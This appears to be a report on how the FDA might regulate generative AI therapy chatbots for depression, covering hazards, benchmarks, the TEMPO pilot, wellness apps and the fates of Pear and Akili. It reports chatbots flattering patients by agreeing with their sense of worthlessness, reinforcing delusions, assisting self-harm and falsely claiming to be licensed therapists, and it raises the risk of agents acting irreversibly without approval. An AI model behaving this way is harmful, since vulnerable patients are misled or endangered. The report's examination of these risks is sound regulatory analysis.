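| Diagnosis and treatment of several conditions related to sadness | A very high standard of evidence; several layers of assessment; validated biological or behavioural markers; long-term research; close monitoring in use |

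Requiring proof of diagnosis would make the first of these versions less convenient than an ordinary over-the-counter product, but the requirement is sensible. EndeavorOTC has no such requirement, so people without a demonstrated attention problem can download it. If a depression product had the same gap, people with severe illness could end up using it.

When one product both diagnoses and treats, a mistake in diagnosis carries over into treatment. An underactive thyroid, for instance, can cause low mood and tiredness. A chatbot that mistook these symptoms for depression might offer weeks of competent therapy while the real illness went untreated. Members concluded that current AI could not reliably exclude other illnesses, judge severity and detect suicidal thoughts.

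A product for several conditions would make these problems worse, and members called its risk the highest of all. They also worried that poorer patients would get a chatbot while others got a person. Jacobson, by contrast, warned the FDA against rigid rules based on a single diagnosis or on prescription, because many patients have more than one disorder. Jacobson is right that many do, but a trial in depression does not show that a chatbot can treat their other disorders.

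### Patients aged 21 or under

Members thought children and adolescents faced much greater risk than adults because their brains are still developing, they vary in maturity, and too much screen time can harm them.

Even for a prescribed chatbot, members wanted large controlled trials in young people, with specialists in children's mental health involved. They also wanted the product to suit the child's stage of development, strictly limit use, protect privacy and send data to a clinician who stays involved throughout. They were strongly uncomfortable with any over-the-counter or autonomous version. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen wanted autonomous therapy tools kept from children and adolescents until companies had proved them safe and effective in adults.

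These conditions would apply only to products that companies submit to the FDA. GAO notes that nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 reported asking an AI chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. Strict requirements protect young people from poor medical devices, but may also leave them with general-purpose chatbots that nobody has tested as treatment.

### Hazards without agreed controls

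At the same meeting, Scott presented examples of what could go wrong with a generative AI treatment.

| Hazard | How it could happen | Possible harm | Controls suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed crisis or inadequate response | The chatbot overlooks suicidal thoughts, responds badly or fails to report a threat | Suicide, self-harm, harm to others | A plan for escalating crises; automatic emergency detection |
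| Misread medical symptoms | A physical illness resembles a mental one, and no clinician examines the patient | The illness goes untreated and worsens | "?" |
| Wrong or inadequate therapy | The chatbot invents content, or fails to notice or adjust to worsening symptoms | Worse mental illness, suicide or self-harm | "?" |

The question marks are Scott's own, presumably meant to invite discussion, and they appear where the FDA had the least to offer. Emergency detection is a recognisable engineering task that a company can test with sample messages. Poor therapy is much harder to detect because each reply may sound reasonable while the treatment as a whole makes no progress.

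Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, described one way a chatbot can make a patient worse. LLMs tend towards sycophancy, agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy. In CBT, the therapist has to question a patient's belief that they are worthless. A chatbot that agrees with that belief may be pleasant to use and still worsen the depression, so user satisfaction is a poor substitute for measuring symptoms.

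### The August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. It covers generative AI in all medical devices, not only psychiatric ones. The paper is not FDA policy. On its web page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency explains that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set out what evidence companies must submit.

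Formal policy may be years away. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that for earlier kinds of AI, the FDA published a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance followed years later. In the meantime, individual decisions set the precedents. The first authorisation of a therapy chatbot could likewise do more to define the requirements than any policy paper.

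### Placing a depression chatbot on the two axes

The FDA proposes to judge the risk of each function on two axes, with risk rising along both. The first is what the function does, from giving non-directive information, to directing someone's action, to taking action under supervision or autonomously. The second is how severe the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output.

In an example from the paper, reported by Innolitics, advice on using hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low on the grid. Advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care is high on the grid, even though it is still only information.

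A depression chatbot does not occupy a single place. The following placements are an illustration, not the FDA's own.

| What the chatbot does | Activity | Consequence of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Explains how avoiding people can prolong depression | Non-directive information | Limited |
| Suggests that the patient meet a friend this week | Directs action | Usually limited |
| Advises whether suicidal thoughts need emergency care | Directs action | Severe |
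| Contacts a crisis service without human approval | Takes action autonomously | Severe |

A single conversation could move from the top of this table to the bottom within minutes. The FDA recognises this and is considering how to assess chats that become more directive. A company that describes its chatbot as educational still cannot stop a patient from mentioning suicide. If the product responds to such messages at all, its maker should plan to test it for severe consequences.

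A disclaimer may not lower the risk. The FDA thinks adding "talk to your doctor" may not make an instruction any less directive, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). The agency is also considering whether products for patients carry more risk than products for clinicians, since patients may be less able to recognise a wrong answer.

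Excessive caution is also an error, because a chatbot that sent every sad user to an emergency department would cause anxiety and lead to unnecessary care.

According to Covington, the scheme has a large gap because the FDA does not explain how the grid relates to device classes I, II and III, or how much evidence each part of the grid would require. A company that placed its depression chatbot at "directs action, severe" would still not know whether it needed a De Novo request or premarket approval.

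### Testing a chatbot like a trainee doctor

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to evaluating chatbots because their possible conversations are too numerous to test. The approach is similar to how medical schools and licensing bodies assess doctors. They can't test a doctor on every patient they might meet, so they examine knowledge and skills, watch trainees with real patients and then continue to check their work. Patricia Arean, a former director at the National Institute of Mental Health, had suggested clinician credentialing as a model at the November 2025 meeting.

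The company would first benchmark the product by running many tests without patients. It would set the scoring and pass marks in advance, and would test the finished product rather than the underlying model alone. Innolitics lists ten elements in four groups.

| Group | What the tests cover | Example for a depression chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger, staying within scope, admitting uncertainty | A user hints at suicide, then insists it was a joke |
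| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge, gathering information, calculations, communication | A user describes low mood but does not mention drinking unless asked |
| Generalisability | Consistency and performance across different groups | The same message in dialect or with spelling mistakes |
| Agentic ability | Safe planning and use of other software | The chatbot must ask before contacting a relative |

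Consistency matters more for generative AI than for a fixed program, because the same message can get a different reply each time. If a chatbot responds unsafely to a certain message in one run out of 50, a tester who tries the message once has a 98% chance of missing the fault. To have a 95% chance of catching it, the tester must run the message about 150 times.

Small error rates also add up over a course of treatment. If one reply in 1,000 is unsafe and a patient gets 500 replies, the chance of at least one unsafe reply is:

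1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

If errors are equally likely throughout, about 39% of patients would get at least one unsafe reply. A company could accurately report that 99.9% of its replies were safe, which sounds much more reassuring.

Benchmarks can also become too easy if the test questions are public, because the model may have seen them in training. The FDA is considering whether independent organisations could run tests and keep the test data. It would also allow another LLM to grade the answers, provided the grader is independent of the company and the model's developer.

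### From benchmarks to patients

A good score does not guarantee good results in practice, so the FDA would add what it calls clinical confirmation. It describes five methods, in increasing order of rigour:

1. Test the device on records of real patients.
2. Run it alongside normal care but hide its output, which the FDA calls shadow deployment.
3. Have trained actors play patients.
4. Ask clinicians to judge the device's work on real cases.
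5. Run a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial.

The agency says that not every device would need a prospective study. A depression chatbot almost certainly should have one, because old records and shadow deployment, where the program runs in the background, are poor ways to test therapy. Shadow deployment can work for a program that reads X-rays, since its answer does not change the image. In therapy, each message from the patient depends on the previous reply. A hidden chatbot could suggest one reply at a time, but nobody would see how the patient would have responded to it.

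Actors solve that problem and let a company simulate a suicidal crisis without endangering anyone. But actors only portray depression, so testing with them can't show whether the chatbot relieves it. A chatbot could pass every test of skill and still fail to help patients, just as a therapist with excellent exam results might. Only a trial with a control group can show whether symptoms fall because of the treatment.

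### Monitoring in place of evidence before sale

The FDA asks whether it could sometimes accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks regularly, having independent clinicians review samples of conversations, and checking for a decline in performance.

Innolitics strongly favours the exchange. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of a device at one time and can bankrupt a company before it has any revenue, whereas monitoring catches failures nobody predicted. The firm has campaigned for this since 2024 and sells services to companies that make such devices, so it has an interest in the outcome.

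The argument is reasonable for safety but much weaker for effectiveness, because monitoring ordinary users provides no control group. Patients in the Mirai trial improved even with the sham app, so a company that monitored a useless chatbot after sale might see a similar improvement and conclude that the chatbot worked.

### The model underneath

Many companies will build their chatbots on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another developer trained. They may know little about its training, and an update by that developer could change how their chatbots respond to suicidal patients.

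The FDA asks how companies should detect and respond to such updates, but offers no single solution. A contract could require the supplier to give notice of changes, and the company could repeat its original benchmarks after each one. Innolitics recommends agreeing with the supplier to stay on a fixed version, and has proposed running a standard test nightly to catch unannounced changes. Change control plans could cover some updates, although Hall Render notes that changes to generative AI are difficult to specify in advance.

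The agency also proposes a voluntary file for foundation models. A model's developer could give the FDA confidential details of its architecture, training data, known failures and update commitments. A chatbot company could then refer to the file in its application without seeing its contents. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the company would still have to prove that its product was safe and effective.

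The FDA acknowledges that developers have little reason to take part. A large AI company may earn only a tiny share of its income from medical devices and may prefer to keep its methods secret. Demand from device makers would have to make the effort worthwhile.

### Agentic systems

An agentic system plans and carries out tasks in several steps, often with other software. An agentic depression chatbot might detect that a patient has missed two sessions, check their calendar, book an appointment and write to their doctor. Some of these tasks are administrative and may fall outside the FDA's remit, but changing a patient's treatment would fall within it.

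An early mistake by an agentic system can lead to others. If the chatbot wrongly classifies a patient as recovered, it might cancel the appointment at which a clinician would have noticed the error. The proposed benchmarks therefore test whether a system detects when its tools fail and whether it waits for human approval before taking an irreversible action. The FDA proposes no separate rules for agentic systems but asks whether they need extra evaluation.

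### What the comments asked for

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the comments came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and foundation model developers, supports the two axes but asks for worked examples, because two companies might place similar products differently. It also opposes sharp boundaries on the grid, warning that companies would design products to fall just inside a lighter category instead of reducing the actual risk.

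The Chamber also objects to treating a product as riskier just because patients use it. It wants the FDA to consider how an output leads to a clinical decision and whether a qualified person reviews it first. This is a fair test, but it would make a depression chatbot that patients use alone at home high-risk, because nobody reviews the output before the patient reads it.

The Chamber prefers testing specific tasks to making broad claims of "competency", which might suggest that software has human-like abilities. The concern is justified, since a label describing a chatbot as "competent in CBT" could easily mislead patients. In practice, the Chamber's approach may differ little from the FDA's, because the FDA's ten elements are already mostly specific tasks.

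Provider groups are more concerned with responsibility. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that they want developers to answer for the safety and performance of these devices because developers are best able to evaluate them. The committee had raised the same problem a year earlier. Andrew Trister of the health technology company Verily noted that the organisations that deploy AI are usually liable, because technology companies have nothing like a doctor's malpractice system. Jacobson accepted that developers should bear primary responsibility when a tool directly causes harm.

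Responses to an earlier FDA request for comments on monitoring AI devices in use were similarly divided. According to Healthcare Dive, patients wanted stronger reporting and medical groups wanted manufacturers to do it, while device companies asked the agency to rely on its existing rules.

### Can the FDA regulate software that does a clinician's work?

The FDA regulates medical products but not the practice of medicine, and states license clinicians. A chatbot that conducts therapy seems to involve both a medical product and the practice of medicine. When the advisory committee first discussed generative AI in November 2024, some members questioned whether the agency should be involved at all, RAPS reported. Others thought responsibility might lie with manufacturers or the health systems that use the products.

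The FDA's basic authority over therapy chatbots is fairly secure. A chatbot sold to treat depression is a device because of its intended use, even if it resembles a therapist. State licensing fits chatbots poorly because the same program can talk to patients in all 50 states at once.

Some of the new proposals have a less certain legal basis. The FDA explicitly leaves open whether it already has the powers they require, and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls the need for legislation an unanswered question. The Chamber argues that a device's position on the risk grid cannot by itself determine its class or route to market, because existing law already governs both.

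The proposal to accept more uncertainty before sale may be the hardest to fit into current law. The FDA can already make monitoring a special control for a class II device. But when Congress let makers of breakthrough devices postpone some evidence, it did not include devices going through De Novo classification. If the FDA authorised a therapy chatbot on weaker evidence in exchange for later monitoring, opponents could argue that the agency had given itself a power that Congress chose to limit.

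## When can digital treatments reach patients without authorisation?

In a pilot called TEMPO, the FDA is already accepting weaker early evidence in exchange for closer monitoring. The pilot lets selected companies treat Medicare patients with devices the FDA has not authorised while collecting data on the results. One of the first four participants offers an AI that delivers CBT by telephone. The FDA relaxed its rules for psychiatric software once before, during the COVID-19 pandemic. A company can also avoid the rules altogether by selling its app as a wellness product, as long as it does not claim to treat a disorder. None of these routes requires a company to prove to the FDA that its product works before patients use it.

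### The pandemic policy

On 14 April 2020 the FDA announced that it would not enforce some device requirements for software that treats psychiatric disorders, a policy known as enforcement discretion. Social distancing had made it hard for patients to see a therapist in person, and more people needed help. According to *Advancing digital health*, the number of US adults reporting symptoms of psychological distress more than tripled between April 2018 and April 2020.

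According to National Law Review's *FDA Issues Enforcement Policy for Digital Health Therapeutic Devices for Psychiatric Disorders* (2020), companies did not need 510(k) clearance and did not have to register with the FDA, list their products or report corrections and removals. The FDA also stopped enforcing the special controls for computerised behavioural therapy, including the requirement for clinical data, so a company could sell an app for depression without testing it in a trial.

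The policy covered non-prescription products and software that worked differently from reSET. It did not exempt therapy apps that the FDA had already cleared, so for reSET and Somryst, Pear still had to meet requirements that a new competitor could ignore.

Eligible conditions included depression, generalised anxiety, insomnia, obsessive compulsive disorder, PTSD, substance use disorder, autism and ADHD. The FDA excluded products for conditions that might need urgent treatment, such as suicidality, if a delay could seriously harm the patient. This exclusion is hard to apply to a depression app, since some of its users will have suicidal thoughts.

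In return, companies had to validate their software, protect it against cyberattacks, manage its risks and label it with precautions and instructions. National Law Review lists no requirement to measure whether patients improved.

Akili released EndeavorRx, the best-known product to reach patients under the policy, a few weeks before the FDA authorised it in June 2020. Families took little extra risk by starting early, because the main trial had ended in 2017 and the FDA was already reviewing the results.

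Akili's adult game, EndeavorOTC, probably relied on the policy too, since it went on sale in June 2023, a year before its clearance. The FDA's registration records do not show how many other products relied on the policy, because their makers did not have to register or list them.

The FDA's *Transition Plan for Medical Devices That Fall Within Enforcement Policies* (2023) explained how the arrangement would end. Companies had to start reporting adverse events on 11 May 2023 and have a 510(k) application accepted for review by 7 November, according to EVERSANA's *Breaking Down Q1 2023 Digital Health Policy Updates* (2023). Acceptance means only that an application is complete enough to review.

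EndeavorOTC fits this timetable, as the file number Albitar and colleagues give for it, K233496, belongs to a 2023 submission. A product could thus move from temporary access to permanent clearance, in this case based on an adult trial without a control group. The clearance records do not show how many companies withdrew their products instead of applying.

### How TEMPO works

The FDA announced the TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) pilot on 5 December 2025 and linked it to ACCESS, a ten-year Medicare payment model that began in July 2026. Under ACCESS, Medicare pays for improvements in patients' health instead of for each service.

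The law firm Hogan Lovells says most providers enrolled in Medicare Part B, which covers outpatient care, can join ACCESS. Medicare expects them to use technology such as telehealth, wearables and apps, and to share care plans with the patient's referring physician. That physician receives a fee for helping to manage the patient.

The behavioural health track covers only depression and anxiety, so treating ADHD, addiction or schizophrenia does not qualify an app to join. Of the other three tracks, one covers early heart, kidney and metabolic disease, another covers established forms of these diseases, and the third covers chronic musculoskeletal pain. The FDA plans to choose up to about ten manufacturers for each track.

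FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* describes the conditions. The device must be finished or nearly so, and clinicians must supervise the outpatient treatment in which patients use it. It must not present a potential for serious risk, and the FDA must not already have authorised it for the proposed use. Selection works as follows:

1. The company sends a statement of interest with its proposed indication and a list of the requirements it wants the FDA not to enforce.
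2. The FDA asks some applicants for more information. This can include evidence that the device is adequately safe, works as designed and could reasonably be expected to help patients.
3. The company proposes a plan for monitoring patients, with performance goals and a statistical analysis plan. It also proposes a timetable for applying for authorisation, and interim reports, perhaps every six months, on adverse events, new risks and progress.
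4. The FDA chooses participants, taking into account whether the company's data plan fits the outcomes that ACCESS measures.

A company can ask the FDA for relief from the rules on investigational devices, informed consent and ethics review, as well as from premarket authorisation. According to *Access Unlocked Part 2* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Manatt, patients must still give enhanced consent after learning that the device is part of an FDA pilot and that their data go to the agency. But if the FDA waives ethics review, no independent committee has to check that the plan treats patients fairly.

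Breakthrough Device designation also requires a "reasonable expectation" of benefit, but it does not allow a company to sell the device. In TEMPO, a similar expectation is enough for a company to start treating patients under ACCESS.

FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) warns that the agency has not yet evaluated the effectiveness of the selected devices for the uses in the pilot. Companies must not present selection as a finding that a product works, and outsiders can easily mistake it for one. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026) infers from Limbic's selection that the FDA has agreed there is "sufficient clinical evidence" to put Limbic's device on the market, but selection shows only that the evidence was sufficient for a pilot.

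The relief applies only within ACCESS. A company that offers the device elsewhere for the same use still needs authorisation. The FDA expects every participating company to apply for authorisation eventually, using data from the pilot.

### The first participants

Dexcom, which makes glucose monitors, became the first participant in the FDA's digital device pilot on 22 July 2026. Michelle Tarver, director of the agency's device centre, said in the announcement that the pilot would produce the real-world evidence needed to ensure that such technologies "truly deliver" for patients (FDA, 2026). Three more companies had joined by 21 August, according to *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot* (Becker's Behavioral Health).

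| Company | Product | Intended patients |
|---|---|---|
| Dexcom | Glucose monitoring with AI-based guidance | People with prediabetes, and people being screened for it or for type 2 diabetes |
| Cadence | Tool that helps clinicians adjust blood pressure medication | Adults with stage 2 hypertension |
| SonderMind | Smartphone app used alongside therapy or medication | Adults aged 22 and over with moderate depression or anxiety |
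| Limbic | Unpacked, an AI voice agent that delivers CBT | Medicare patients with clinically significant depression or anxiety |

The pilot is open to generative AI. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has included generative AI devices and gives Limbic as an example. Becker's Behavioral Health also counts Cadence's product as generative AI, but Innolitics describes it as algorithm-driven and says Dexcom's product uses generative AI. The FDA's own description of the Dexcom program mentions only "AI insights".

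The pilot is for US manufacturers, but the FDA defines that term leniently, which may explain the selection of Limbic, a company with its headquarters in London. The definition includes any legal entity of a US state that has a federal tax number and keeps the required device records at an FDA-registered facility in the country.

Both behavioural health products exclude some high-risk patients. SonderMind's is not for people with suicidality, manic episodes, psychosis or PTSD, according to MedTech Dive. Limbic's exclusions include suicidal ideation, psychotic disorders, dementia, eating disorders, and frailty in people over 80. These limits make the pilot safer, but it will not test the products in the patients for whom a mistake would be most dangerous.

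### The evidence for Unpacked

Patients using Unpacked have scheduled 20-minute phone sessions with the voice agent. They can use a landline, which suits older people without a smartphone. Limbic set up its own medical group to take part in ACCESS. The group's clinicians review sessions and progress, receive safety alerts in real time and can take over treatment. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that the company's application ran to more than 100 pages and included nine peer-reviewed clinical studies.

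The software adds safety checks to a general-purpose LLM. Before each reply, it screens the patient's message for risk and sends a patient who may be in danger to a human. Otherwise, it infers the patient's state of mind and writes a narrow set of instructions for the LLM. It then checks the LLM's draft reply before the patient hears it.

Innolitics describes the most informative public study, which Rollwage and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. They randomly assigned 227 volunteers with concerns such as low mood or worry to a single session with a licensed human therapist, an LLM alone, or the same LLM with Limbic's checks. Twenty-two clinicians then rated the transcripts on a scale normally used to assess CBT therapists, without knowing which of the three had conducted each session.

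Limbic's version scored an average of 4.5, and the LLM alone scored 3.2. Limbic's version also outperformed the human therapists, with about three-quarters of its sessions passing a threshold that only the best tenth of theirs reached. The investigators repeated the comparison with four underlying models (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3). The models' scores varied when they worked alone but converged when Limbic's checks were added. This is encouraging for Limbic, which may have to replace its model when the supplier retires it.

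The study tested whether the AI conducts a session well. It did not measure whether anyone's depression improved, and the volunteers did not report being at risk of harming themselves. A single good session is also weak evidence of how the AI would perform over weeks of treatment, when it would have to detect that a patient was not getting better and adjust its approach.

Limbic's published figures leave its crisis detection hard to judge. The study reports an F1 score of 0.69 for the risk detector, from a set of 2,626 messages that appears to include some the developers used to tune it. F1 combines precision, the share of alerts that are correct, with recall, the share of risky messages that the detector catches:

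F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detector that catches 69% of risky messages, with 69% of its alerts correct, has an F1 score of 0.69. So does one that catches every risky message but is wrong in 47% of its alerts. The first would be alarming in a therapy product, while the second might be acceptable if clinicians had time to check the alerts. The FDA would need precision and recall separately to tell them apart.

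### Selling a treatment as wellness

Limbic had tried its technology on the public before joining TEMPO. The *Nature Medicine* paper also analyses 19,674 conversations with 8,920 users, most of whom used a well-being app that anyone in North America could download. Innolitics recommends that other companies take a similar approach, starting with a low-risk use, perhaps as a wellness product, and seeking authorisation for riskier uses later.

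Digital treatments can reach patients without authorisation under the FDA's general wellness guidance. The agency does not enforce device requirements for a product if it is low risk and the company promotes it only for general wellness. The company can make claims about general health, such as reducing stress, sleeping better or feeling less isolated. It can also mention a chronic condition if a healthy lifestyle is well known to reduce the risk of that condition or help people live with it. The FDA's examples in 2020 included software that encourages healthy choices to help people live well with depression or anxiety.

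A company can therefore advertise an app as helping people with depression to live well through exercise, but not as treating their depression. To make the first claim, it does not have to run a trial, record outcomes or put a clinician in charge. *Regulatory considerations to keep pace with innovation in digital health products* cites an estimate that developers released more than 90,000 health apps in 2020, most of them for wellness management.

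Ash, a chatbot from Slingshot AI, shows how closely a wellness product can resemble therapy. It runs on a foundation model built for psychology and helps users with stress and relationship problems. According to the FDA summary, Thomas Hull, a clinical psychologist, presented the company's case to the FDA's advisers in November 2025. He argued that people are turning to generative AI because they cannot get other help, and that a well-designed model can benefit them at low risk. On this view, the FDA's existing policy already deals with the main risks, and strict new rules for wellness chatbots are unnecessary.

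Committee member John Torous asked how Slingshot separates wellness from medical use and how it tells users about risks. Hull replied that Slingshot tells users repeatedly, before and during use, that Ash cannot diagnose and that they must use it alongside professional care.

That answer partly undermines the wellness label. Someone who wants to argue less with a partner does not need professional care, so the notice seems to be written for users who may have a disorder. The company also cannot ensure that these users see a professional. Many people who turn to a chatbot because they can't find a therapist will have no professional care to combine it with.

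Other speakers criticised wellness chatbots in general. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research called the FDA's distinction flawed because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association described a grey area in which companies market products for one purpose and people use them for another.

The most serious evidence came from the researchers Agnew and Ong, who reported that general-purpose LLMs had reinforced users' delusions and given dangerous advice, including help with self-harm. Some chatbots also falsely claimed to be licensed therapists. These findings do not show that Ash behaves the same way, and Slingshot could reasonably expect a model built for psychology to be safer. But the wellness policy does not require Slingshot to test whether it is, or to publish the results.

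Two measures could reduce the risk without treating every supportive chatbot as a medical device. Chase Chick, head of Gray Sky AI, supported the rule against medical claims but wanted a licensed clinician available whenever an AI offers health support. In Gray Sky's app, a counsellor steps in if a conversation raises a concern such as abuse. Wright proposed a public register of FDA-cleared mental health products, so that people could at least tell which ones the agency had reviewed.

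### State laws

States can restrict AI therapy even where the FDA does not. Fierce Healthcare reports that several are introducing measures against autonomous AI therapy.

In August 2025, Illinois passed one of the strictest laws, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. It allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy, and forbids them to let AI conduct therapeutic communication with clients. Utah's law of the same year is more permissive. It requires makers of mental health chatbots to disclose that users are talking to an AI, and limits their sale of users' health information.

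The Illinois law seems to conflict with TEMPO. Enforcement discretion covers only the FDA's own requirements, so a clinician in Illinois who supervised a product like Unpacked could satisfy the FDA and still break state law. A wellness app may find it easier to comply, even if no clinician supervises its AI, because the act exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy.

### What each route leaves unknown

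| | Pandemic policy | TEMPO | Wellness sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted claim | Treatment of a psychiatric disorder | Treatment of depression or anxiety, within ACCESS | General wellness or healthy living |
| FDA assessment before use | None of individual products | Safety and likely benefit, but not effectiveness | None |
| Clinician involved | Not always | Yes | Not required |
| Outcome data for the FDA | Not required | Required | Not required |
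| Application for authorisation | Due by November 2023 | Expected, on an agreed timetable | Not required |

TEMPO should produce much better evidence about harm than the other two routes, because companies monitor their patients and report adverse events to the FDA. A wellness app may have far more users, but if one has a crisis and stops using the app, the company may never find out why.

Evidence of benefit will be weaker because the FDA does not ask TEMPO participants for a control group. Patients in ACCESS also receive care from clinicians, which could account for some of their improvement.

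A company like Limbic is both manufacturer and provider, so under this payment model good results bring it income from Medicare as well as support for its application to the FDA. It therefore has reason to favour patients who are likely to recover and to keep in touch with those who are doing well. A fixed analysis plan limits this bias only if it includes everyone who started treatment, even those who stopped replying.

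### Is early access worth the uncertainty?

Ross Harper, Limbic's chief executive, argues that the existing rules predate generative AI and that there are too few clinicians to meet demand. An AI that conducts the sessions lets each clinician look after more patients, including older people, who are underrepresented in therapy. In *New year, new digital therapeutics pilot*, an expert told Healthcare Brew that TEMPO was a potential "middle ground" between launching in an app store and getting FDA clearance.

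Early use can also fill gaps that conventional trials leave. The Mirai trial of Rejoyn excluded everyone over 64, but most Medicare patients are older. For a patient who would otherwise get no therapy, a supervised product with uncertain benefit may be a reasonable choice.

Newberger (2025), in *You Better Move Fast*, questions whether the FDA has statutory authority to let some devices onto the market without authorisation through its TEMPO pilot while requiring it for similar devices outside the pilot. For example, the agency had recently warned that there was no assurance that uncleared blood pressure products were safe and effective, yet TEMPO accepts uncleared products for hypertension.

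Newberger also thought it would be extraordinarily odd to demand premarket authorisation from a company whose device was already in clinical use and earning money from Medicare. The FDA has since confirmed that it expects companies in that position to obtain authorisation. In answer to another of Newberger's questions, it has also said that participants should generally register and list their devices.

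The FDA has not explained in its published answers what happens if the data are disappointing. Clinicians and patients may by then depend on the product, which would make withdrawing it harder than refusing it at the start. The FDA could reduce that risk by agreeing in advance on results that would end a company's participation. It could also ask companies with more eligible patients than they can treat to choose by lottery who starts first. The patients still waiting would provide a comparison group, though a less convincing one than a sham control.

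## What happened to authorised products once they were on sale?

Neither of the two companies that pioneered authorised treatment apps built a lasting business. Pear Therapeutics, which made reSET, went bankrupt in 2023. Akili, which made EndeavorRx, moved away from prescriptions that year and was sold in 2024. FDA authorisation allows a company to sell an app but doesn't require anyone to pay for it, and several insurers still classify these products as unproven. Medicare began paying for some of them in January 2025, but few patients have benefited so far.

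### Pear Therapeutics

Pear raised more than $400 million from venture capitalists. In 2021 it went public by merging with a shell company set up for that purpose, in a deal worth $1.6 billion. According to Fierce Biotech's *Pear pulped*, it earned $4.2 million that year and spent nearly $110 million. In 2022 it earned about $12.7 million and spent more than $136 million.

Pear Therapeutics reported that doctors wrote more than 14,000 prescriptions for its apps in 2021, above its target of 12,500, but patients filled only about 51% of them. To explain its income to investors, the company used a hypothetical 100 prescriptions, of which patients would fill half and Pear would be paid for half of those, or 25. Its actual revenue was about $300 per prescription written, although its apps cost more than $1,000 in 2022, according to Healthcare Brew.

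Pear had hoped to quadruple its revenue in 2022. It cut that forecast almost in half during the year and still missed the new target of $14 million to $16 million, STAT (2023) reported. In April 2023 it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which gave it time to sell its assets under court protection. It also announced that it would lay off 170 people, 92% of its workforce.

Four companies divided the assets at an auction in May.

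| Buyer | Main assets | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Nox Health | Somryst | $3.9 million |
| Harvest Bio | reSET, reSET-O, several products in development, the PearConnect commercial platform | $2.03 million |
| Click Therapeutics | Patents for Pear's development platform | $70,000 |
| Welt | Migraine program | $50,000 |

The total of $6.05 million was less than a fifth of Pear's $32 million debt, according to Axios (2023). Somryst, which had the best trial evidence of Pear's three authorised apps, accounted for almost two-thirds of the total. But its buyer, Nox, already specialised in sleep, so the price may reflect how well the app suited Nox's business as much as the quality of the trials.

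reSET and reSET-O soon changed hands again. PursueCare, an addiction treatment provider, acquired them in December 2023 and relaunched them in October 2024, according to HLTH (2024). It offers them to health plans as part of its own online treatment, so the apps no longer have to support a company by themselves.

Pear's chief executive, Corey McCann, blamed insurers, who could refuse to pay for treatments that were "clinically necessary, effective and cost-saving". HLTH also points to a lack of billing codes, without which insurers did not reimburse the products. Both explanations are reasonable but incomplete, because Pear also needed many more patients. Even if patients had filled every prescription in 2021 and insurers had paid $1,000 for each, Pear would have received about $14 million, roughly an eighth of what it spent.

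### Akili

Akili went public in 2022. After poor sales, it switched from a prescription to an over-the-counter model in 2023 and was sold the following year, according to Healthcare Brew. Akili's leaders, like Pear's, partly blamed the lack of insurance coverage.

Once Akili sold directly to adults, it no longer had to persuade a doctor or an insurer, but customers had to pay for the game themselves because most health plans exclude non-prescription apps. EndeavorOTC also had to compete with cheap or free wellness products in the same app stores. According to the FDA summary, Andy Molnar, a digital health specialist, told the agency's advisers in November 2025 that few people use digital therapeutics because of unclear regulation and confusion with unregulated wellness apps.

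### Rejoyn

Otsuka and Click launched Rejoyn, their app for depression, in August 2024, more than four months after the FDA cleared it, BioWorld reported. Otsuka sells it to patients, employers, healthcare providers and health systems, according to the Peterson Health Technology Institute's review *Virtual Solutions for Depression and Anxiety* (2025). The app could therefore earn money from several sources besides insurers. Otsuka is also an established drug company, so it can survive slow sales for longer than Pear could.

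There is little public evidence of how many people use Rejoyn. By September 2025, an analysis of Medicare billing data had found only 446 patients treated under the new codes for all digital mental health products combined, which suggests that few Rejoyn patients have Medicare.

Some authorised products take even longer to reach patients. The FDA cleared MamaLift Plus, the app for postpartum depression, in April 2024. Nine months later, the app's website listed it as not yet available for patient use (Viveiros, 2025, *Medicare covers FDA approved mental health digital therapeutics*).

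### Why Boehringer gave up the rights to Motivista

In 2020 the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim agreed to sell Motivista, the schizophrenia app then called CT-155, worldwide. Click would do most of the research and development. The deal was worth more than $500 million, plus a share of sales for Click.

On 9 April 2026 the companies announced that Boehringer was handing all responsibility for the product, including marketing rights, to Click. Fierce Biotech's *Boehringer hands over funding, marketing rights for Click’s digital therapeutic* reports that Boehringer also invested $50 million in Click and promised a further undisclosed sum to help bring the app to patients. Singh's (2026) *Click Therapeutics Cuts Over 25% Of Staff After $50M Raise* reports that within days Click was cutting more than a quarter of its staff.

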